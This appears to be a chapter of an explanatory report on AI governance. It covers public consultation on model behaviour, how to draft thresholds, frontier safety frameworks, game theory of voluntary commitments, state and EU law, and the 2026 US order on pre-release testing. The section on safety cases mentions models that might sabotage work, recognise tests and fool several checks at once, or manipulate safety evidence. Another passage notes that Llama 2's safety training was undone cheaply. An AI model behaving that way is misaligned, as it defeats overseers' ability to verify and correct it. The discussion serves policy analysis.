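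OpenAI compared the participants' choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading.

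Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It rejected participants' wish for more political content tailored to particular people because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put this off to do more research first.

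There are good reasons not to treat such a survey as a vote. OpenAI points out that participants judged examples in isolation and did not have to weigh, for example, adults' freedom to read erotica against children's safety. OpenAI used their judgments as evidence and made the decision itself, but it never asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults after all. When critics objected, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), but nobody had elected it to relax the rule either. By late March 2026 OpenAI had dropped the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes trouble keeping references to incest and bestiality out of the material, public pressure over child safety and mental health, and a shift towards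 business customers. OpenAI had postponed, promised and abandoned the feature within seven months, and the survey seems to have had little to do with the outcome.

### Giving people time to deliberate

A quick survey records what people think before they have studied a question. In a deliberative poll, organisers give a representative sample of people balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and put questions to experts, and then ask what they think.

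Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative forum on AI agents, systems that can act for their users, in November 2025. It involved 503 people from the United States and India, and six companies took part: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those tasks if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to suit their culture, but preferred that the agent ask about it rather than guess from their location or language.

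A product designer could use these instructions, but in their accounts of the forum, neither Stanford nor Meta names a product that changed because of it.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held another poll in October 2025, on Colorado's act covering AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Lawmakers rather than companies would have to revise that act. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups help show whether opinions changed because of the discussions or would have changed anyway.

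Citizens' assemblies take longer and usually let participants choose the issues and write the proposals. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and approved 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. On average, participants left with a more favourable view of AI, so their demands for more regulation did not come from growing hostility to it.

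The organisers had written to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 completed a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers partly corrected for this when they chose the final 40.

The assembly's proposals were non-binding recommendations to politicians and society. An Irish citizens' jury on AI in healthcare was also advisory. Its 24 members met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a full citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026.

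Such groups are well suited to deciding what a rule should protect and who should pay for it. They would struggle to set the hacking-test score at which a company must restrict a model, and that score might be out of date before they could meet again.

### Whom people trust to make the rules

Most Americans have little confidence in the government or in companies to handle AI well. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 67% had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively" and 59% had little or none in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly". Since the two questions are about different tasks, the figures don't show that people would rather have companies write the rules.

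Doubts about the government also depend on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of doubters fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats between 2024, when a Democrat was president, and 2026, when a Republican was. A regulator that both parties saw as independent might therefore inspire more confidence than either party's administration.

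Many of the people who doubt the government still want it to act. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in May 2026, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (Weingarten, 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows*).

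An earlier Gallup survey asked more directly who should make the rules and allowed more than one answer. In that survey, 54% of respondents chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules. A larger share, 72%, wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release.

In Switzerland, the questionnaire sent out before the citizens' assembly included the question "Who should bear the primary responsibility for the governance of AI and its impacts?" The most common answers were the Swiss government (31%), "don't know" (27%) and independent oversight bodies (17%), while 6% chose technology companies. When asked whom they trusted to develop and use AI responsibly, 57% of respondents expressed high trust in universities and research institutes, 42% in Swiss authorities and 10% in technology companies.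 Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and the invitation was for an event at a university, so the figure for universities may be too high.

The public's general trust in an institution is a poor guide to whether it should write AI rules. Gallup (2026) found in June that 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, while only 9% had that much confidence in Congress. But Congress can pass a law that binds every developer in the country, and voters can replace its members.

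### People with less of a voice

Current users already influence a company without formal consultation. The company can study what they ask for, read their complaints and see how many cancel their subscriptions. Business customers have more influence because each brings in more money.

People who don't use AI have none of these means of influence, although it can still affect them. A criminal may use a model to break into their hospital's computers, or an employer may use one to reject their job application. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, according to Pew's survey. Anthropic's experiment excluded the people who knew least about the technology, and the Swiss organisers suspected that the subject's technical nature had discouraged some people from replying. Huang and colleagues recommend more education and more time to deliberate when consulting communities with little experience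 of AI, which would be better than leaving them out.

People outside the United States have still less say. The disability principle that Anthropic took from a sample of Americans applied to Claude's users everywhere. OpenAI's study was international, but a third of the participants were American, and the other 670 or so were spread over 18 countries, an average of 37 each. That is too few to show what people in Kenya or Chile want, and all the participants could read English. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*, a summary of a conference session, mentions 2.6 billion people who are offline and many countries with little capacity to make AI policy. A government with nobody to evaluate a frontier model can make only limited use of a seat at the United Nations.

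OpenAI suggests that future models could have several sets of defaults, reflecting different values. This could work for matters like humour, politeness or sexual content, where one country's choice mostly affects its own residents. It wouldn't work for a model that helps people build biological weapons, because one country's choice would put everyone else at risk.

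## Writing the rule

A norm has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a developer has kept it. Much of the existing guidance is too vague for that. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to set limits on the risks they will tolerate and to check them before deciding to build or release a model. It quotes NIST's advice that if a system poses unacceptable risks, work on it should stop "until risks can be sufficiently managed". Each developer has to decide for itself what "unacceptable" and "sufficiently" mean, so almost any release could comply.

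### The parts of a usable rule

A usable rule states whom it covers, what triggers it, what it requires, what counts as evidence, which exceptions apply and when someone will review it. The table rewrites the promise to "release responsibly" in this form for one danger, models that can break into computer networks. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | "Release responsibly", rewritten |
|---|---|
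| Coverage | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model to the public or publishes its weights, and anyone who publishes a modified version |
| Trigger | The model breaks into at least half of an agreed set of simulated company networks, using up to $1,000 of computing power per attempt |
| Duty | For 60 days, the developer offers the model only to vetted defenders, on its own computers. It may then open access to the public, with safeguards against hacking. It may publish the weights only if outside testers, with $20,000 to spend on retraining, cannot bring the model back up to the trigger |
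| Evidence | A report by testers whom the developer did not choose, published 14 days before public release |
| Exceptions | The restrictions end if an independent reviewer confirms that anyone can already download an equally capable model. People who modify a model may rely on the original report, unless they set out to add hacking skills or remove safeguards |
| Review | Every six months, and within 14 days of a downloadable model reaching the trigger |

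People who modify models can undo the original safeguards, so the rule covers them too. Few of them could afford to run tests on simulated networks, so for harmless changes they may rely on the original developer's report. Someone other than the developer has to confirm the exception for models that already have a downloadable equivalent, because a developer eager to release would be quick to claim that one exists.

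Precise rules also go out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) originally required the company to reassess its models every three months. The company found that its teams were running frequent tests instead of better ones, and in 2024 it changed the interval to six months. It later stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models would need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". A general duty lasts longer but leaves more to the judgment of whoever interprets it. Regular review makes it easier to keep a rule precise, because people don't expect the first figures to be permanent.

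### Choosing a threshold

A threshold is the measured point at which a rule starts to apply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) uses two. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

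| Threshold | Figure or category in law | How to evade it | What can overtake it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations (California), 10²⁵ (EU) | Train a small model on a large one's answers | More efficient training | Misses small models that specialise in biology |
| Measured capability | No set score; California has large developers define their own thresholds | Test with weak tools or a small budget | Better software around the model | A test score may be a poor guide to real harm |
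| Company revenue | $500 million a year (California) | Release through a separate company | Cheaper training, which lets smaller firms build dangerous models | Exempts a rich start-up with no sales |
| Number of users | 45 million a month in the EU, for the largest online platforms and search engines | Reach people through other companies' apps | Downloads, which leave no count of users | One user may be enough for a catastrophe |
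| Type of use | Hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses (EU) | Declare a different purpose | Uses that nobody thought to list | Can burden a trivial tool in a listed field |

Legislators like to use compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training ends, without testing for anything dangerous. But it is only a rough sign of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as one estimate has it, then in two years a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth of that, which is far below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. Compute is therefore better for choosing which models to test than for deciding which are dangerous. The European law allows for this, since a developer can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate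 smaller models.

Basing a rule's scope on revenue is a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork. The number of users suits harms that grow with an audience, such as bad health advice, and the type of use suits decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan.

Capability is closest to the danger itself, but it can be very hard to measure. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts it as met if capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the earlier rate, and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

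In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the company's unredacted figures and calculated 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this judgement on what it expected from future models. Including expectations lets a company act before the evidence is complete, but it also makes the decision harder to check, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private.

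### When people copy and modify a model

A compute threshold works best when a few companies each train new models from scratch. Once the weights are public, the most dangerous change to a model may be one of the cheapest. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The researchers who undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training for less than $200 used far less than that. California counts the original training together with later modifications, but an individual who strips out the safeguards and uploads the result would not meet its $500 million revenue threshold.

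Rules that apply only at first release have a similar weakness. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google thinks the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This spares Google from retesting every small update. But users can get more out of an unchanged model by building better tools around it, and if a developer has published a model's weights, other people may release hundreds of versions that the developer never sees.

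Anthropic now also reports every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly available models, whether or not it has released a new one. This suits a technology already in use much better than reporting only at release. An open-weight model can't be recalled, but a new assessment can warn defenders and give websites a reason to stop hosting the most dangerous versions.

### What the frontier safety frameworks require

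A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Google's current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares how the three frameworks treat biological and chemical weapons.

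| Developer | Capability level | Required safeguard | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, access controls, a continuing search for jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Tested safeguards, a written safety case, and stronger security for the weights | "The appropriate governance function" |
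| OpenAI | Meaningfully helps novices to create known threats | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |

In each case, people inside the company decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and Google doesn't identify these people. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes Google's document as better than earlier versions but thin on governance. The main improvement is a set of lower capability levels for risks that are significant but not severe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI's document is a weak commitment because it generally doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

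The companies also disagree about which dangers to include. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass persuasion as a risk to assess before release and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. Google still lists a level for harmful manipulation, though it calls that level exploratory. The same persuasive ability could therefore trigger a review at Google but not at OpenAI.

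### The retreat from promises to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic later weakened parts of the policy. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped the requirement that its security be able to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak.

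Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. So when Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, the policy called for ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of its own staff and AI systems, and outside review, but not a halt.

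Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that conditional promises are also hard to keep because they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

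Even so, the company has recently been more cautious than its policy requires. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve alignment and the security of its weights, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable."

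Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. Lifland, who favours a much longer slowdown, expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Using his model, he estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Both steps are voluntary, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

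### Clauses about rivals

All three companies take into account what their competitors do. The argument is based on marginal risk, since strict safeguards achieve little if a rival's equally capable model has weak ones.

Google applies this reasoning to both releases and security. When it decides whether to release a model, it may consider whether similar public models have weaker protections. It may also secure a model's weights less than it recommends if that level matches other developers' security for similar models. Google measures dangerous capabilities against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release doesn't affect whether a model has reached a critical level, though it can affect whether Google finds the remaining risk acceptable.

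OpenAI attaches more conditions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a more protective level".

Anthropic may cite competitors to justify going ahead despite high risk across the industry, but it has no clause that lowers a particular safeguard. If that justification plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must approve it. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation.

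A promise to stay stricter than the competition rules out a race to the bottom only if companies measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose developers A and B each block 95% of attempted misuse. Each promises to stay two percentage points above the other but underestimates the other's safeguards by five points, perhaps because its testers try harder to break a competitor's product than their own.

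B scores A at 90% and relaxes its own safeguards to 92%. A then scores B at 87% and relaxes to 89%, after which B scores A at 84% and relaxes to 86%. After these three moves, B lets through 14% of attempts instead of 5%, and both companies believe they have kept their promise. A third developer with hardly any safeguards would make this worse, because A and B could both cut theirs much further and still be stricter than it is.

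Better drafting could prevent much of this. The same independent testers could measure both models, and the rule could set a minimum standard that applies whatever rivals do. It could also bar a developer from justifying weaker safeguards by citing a competitor that had already relaxed its own under a similar clause. The exception should end when the rival fixes or withdraws its model, which can happen within days if the model is hosted. If the rival has published the weights, the exception may have to be permanent.

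### Safety cases

Anthropic's policy now relies on "strong arguments" instead of fixed lists of safeguards, and Google requires a safety case for any model that reaches a critical level. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks that main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can find the weakest claim. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long had to write safety cases.

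The simplest safety case is that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. As models improve, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model has no tendency to cause it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes the second approach to the risk that its own models might sabotage its work. One of its eight main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims) that the company has failed to notice. Four further claims support this, drawing on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and tests of how they behave.

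Several lines of evidence are much stronger than one only if they fail independently. If four independent checks each had a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous model, all four would miss it one time in 625. But a model that recognised when it was being tested might fool several checks at once, and the chance of all four missing it could be much closer to one in five. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a safety case, and could then manipulate the evidence.

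A safety case can also omit the most important threat. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. And someone who expects a system to be safe may write the case as a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. The review also found that a competent study would have identified the fault.

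Someone also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately do this for the whole industry. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block a model but expects their judgments to be disputed, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

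Safety cases suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. After an incident with a hosted model, Google can revise its safety case and strengthen its safeguards. A developer that publishes weights has to argue in advance for the safety of versions that other people have yet to make.

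## Turning a voluntary practice into a binding rule

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Some voluntary practices last anyway, because each developer is better off keeping them as long as its rivals do. Others last only if developers are penalized for dropping them. A simple model from game theory shows the difference.

### When a promise is enough

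Suppose two developers each decide whether to adopt a safeguard, such as an outside test before every release. If both adopt it, they avoid the scandals that would hurt the whole industry, and each gets a payoff of 4. If neither does, each gets 2. A developer that adopts it alone gets 1, because it pays for the tests and loses customers to a faster rival. The outcome depends on how much the rival gains by not adopting the safeguard.

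| Payoff for holding out alone | If the other developer adopts | If the other does not | What keeps both adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adopting pays more (4 against 3) | Holding out pays more (2 against 1) | Trust |
| 5 | Holding out pays more (5 against 4) | Holding out pays more (2 against 1) | A penalty above 1 |

Game theorists call the version with a payoff of 3 a stag hunt. Mutual adoption is stable because neither developer wants to drop the safeguard while the other keeps it, but neither wants to adopt it alone. If a developer thinks the other will adopt with probability q, adopting is worth 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, on average. Holding out is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Adopting is therefore better whenever q is above one half, and a credible public promise may be enough to raise q above that level.

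With a payoff of 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Holding out is now worth 2 + 3q, 1 more than adopting, however much the developers trust each other. A penalty above 1 for holding out makes adopting the better choice. If regulators catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to be above 4.

Developers can sometimes penalize each other for dropping a safeguard, because they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each of two developers threatens to abandon the safeguard for good if the other does. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so it gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The threat fails if nobody notices the cheating, or if a developer expects the next model to decide the whole race. If either developer carries out the threat, the public loses both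 companies' safeguards.

### Publishing a safety framework

Publishing a safety framework resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. A developer that publishes its framework reveals few secrets and loses few customers to rivals that don't. The practice first spread through voluntary promises. The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They faced no penalty for being late, and several missed the deadline.

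The European Union was the first to impose a legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and to report serious incidents to regulators. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. A company that signs agrees to write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and submit a report on each model before release. It has to publish only a summary, and only if that helps reduce the risk. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

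| Rule | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a framework by February 2025 | May 2024 |
| EU AI Act and its code | Give regulators a framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
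| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's and New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

The European rules give developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 extra time to comply, until August 2027.

California went further than Europe on publication. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its whole framework, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive details, and follow it. If the developer makes an important change, it must publish the new version and explain why within 30 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models. Anthropic could still drop its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, but it would break the law if it kept the promise in its framework and ignored it.

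New York has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits matter because the other state laws leave developers to describe their own compliance.

The penalties in New York and California are small relative to the revenue of the companies they target. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer subject to those duties. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. California's maximum is also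 $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same $50 billion company could face a fine of $1.5 billion.

A fine of 0.2% may be enough to make a company publish a document, since publishing costs little and most large developers already do it. The fine is much less likely to make a company report an embarrassing incident that nobody else has noticed, because the report might lose the company a large contract and the chance of getting caught may be low.

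The low fines were among the concessions made to reach agreement. New York's legislature had passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's before signing it that December. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 a year later. The rule that survived in both states was the one the leading companies already followed, which made it easier to pass but limited how much it could change what they did.

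### The order on government testing

Government testing before release is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that waits for officials to examine its model may lose weeks of sales to one that doesn't, and the tests may uncover problems that delay the release further.

Government testing of new AI models began voluntarily, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make the tests transparent to the public or include every frontier developer. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) expanded the programme in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

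By then, the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials, and the White House was preparing an executive order. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. He said he disliked parts of the text and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). He also didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave a different reason, that several technology executives couldn't attend.

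Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. The administration's main change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. If open-weight models trail closed models by three months, a 90-day review would have used up that entire lead. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the shorter period to David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, who also helped keep the process voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

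Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

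Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't specify when the public gets the model. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, and nothing limits how long their exclusive access may last. News reports nevertheless often described this as a 30-day review before public release.

Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser at the White House, also pushed for a disclaimer, which became section 3(c). Under it, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute liked that the order was voluntary, but worried that the government could use the NSA director's broad discretion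 against companies it was fighting with.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Three weeks later, before the government had designed the process, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release to partners the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

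OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone, but on 26 June it announced a limited preview of Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names of organisations to the government and received feedback on them.

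In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT‑5.6 Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged that the model had not crossed the "critical" threshold, the most dangerous class of cyber risk under the company's own rules. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But it also said that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

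CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The delay may have led to better safeguards, but nobody outside the talks can tell how much of any improvement came from the government's tests and how much OpenAI would have made anyway.

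### The framework left unpublished

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to share unclassified details with everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The order makes the hacking test classified but does not call for secrecy about the framework as a whole.

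Most of what the public knows about Trump's AI framework comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, would take part.

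Companies could not photograph or scan the final document, so even those that had seen it had to work from memory. The document had no procedure for reporting incidents to the public. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that one person described the definition of a covered model as, in effect, the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

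Secrecy weakens even a voluntary rule. In a stag hunt, a developer adopts a safeguard because it expects others to do the same, but it can't expect others to follow a rule that it and its rivals haven't read. Semafor reported a related industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the process. Smaller developers and those that publish their models were mostly left out. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) sums up their argument that secrecy favours the largest companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear.

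Keeping the hacking test itself secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and attackers might learn from them. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners or settling disagreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and suggests that independent, federally funded research centres do the assessments.

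### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics across the political spectrum say that the government now in effect runs a licensing system for the most powerful AI models, meaning that a company must have official permission before it can sell one. The White House denies this.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that several steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created it. It says the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else may have it. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 only two weeks after export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

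The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), complaining that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. CNBC then reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that a new government cybersecurity programme, Gold Eagle, would let the White House approve which companies could use new models early. CNBC also included the White House's reply that it does not approve private companies' releases.

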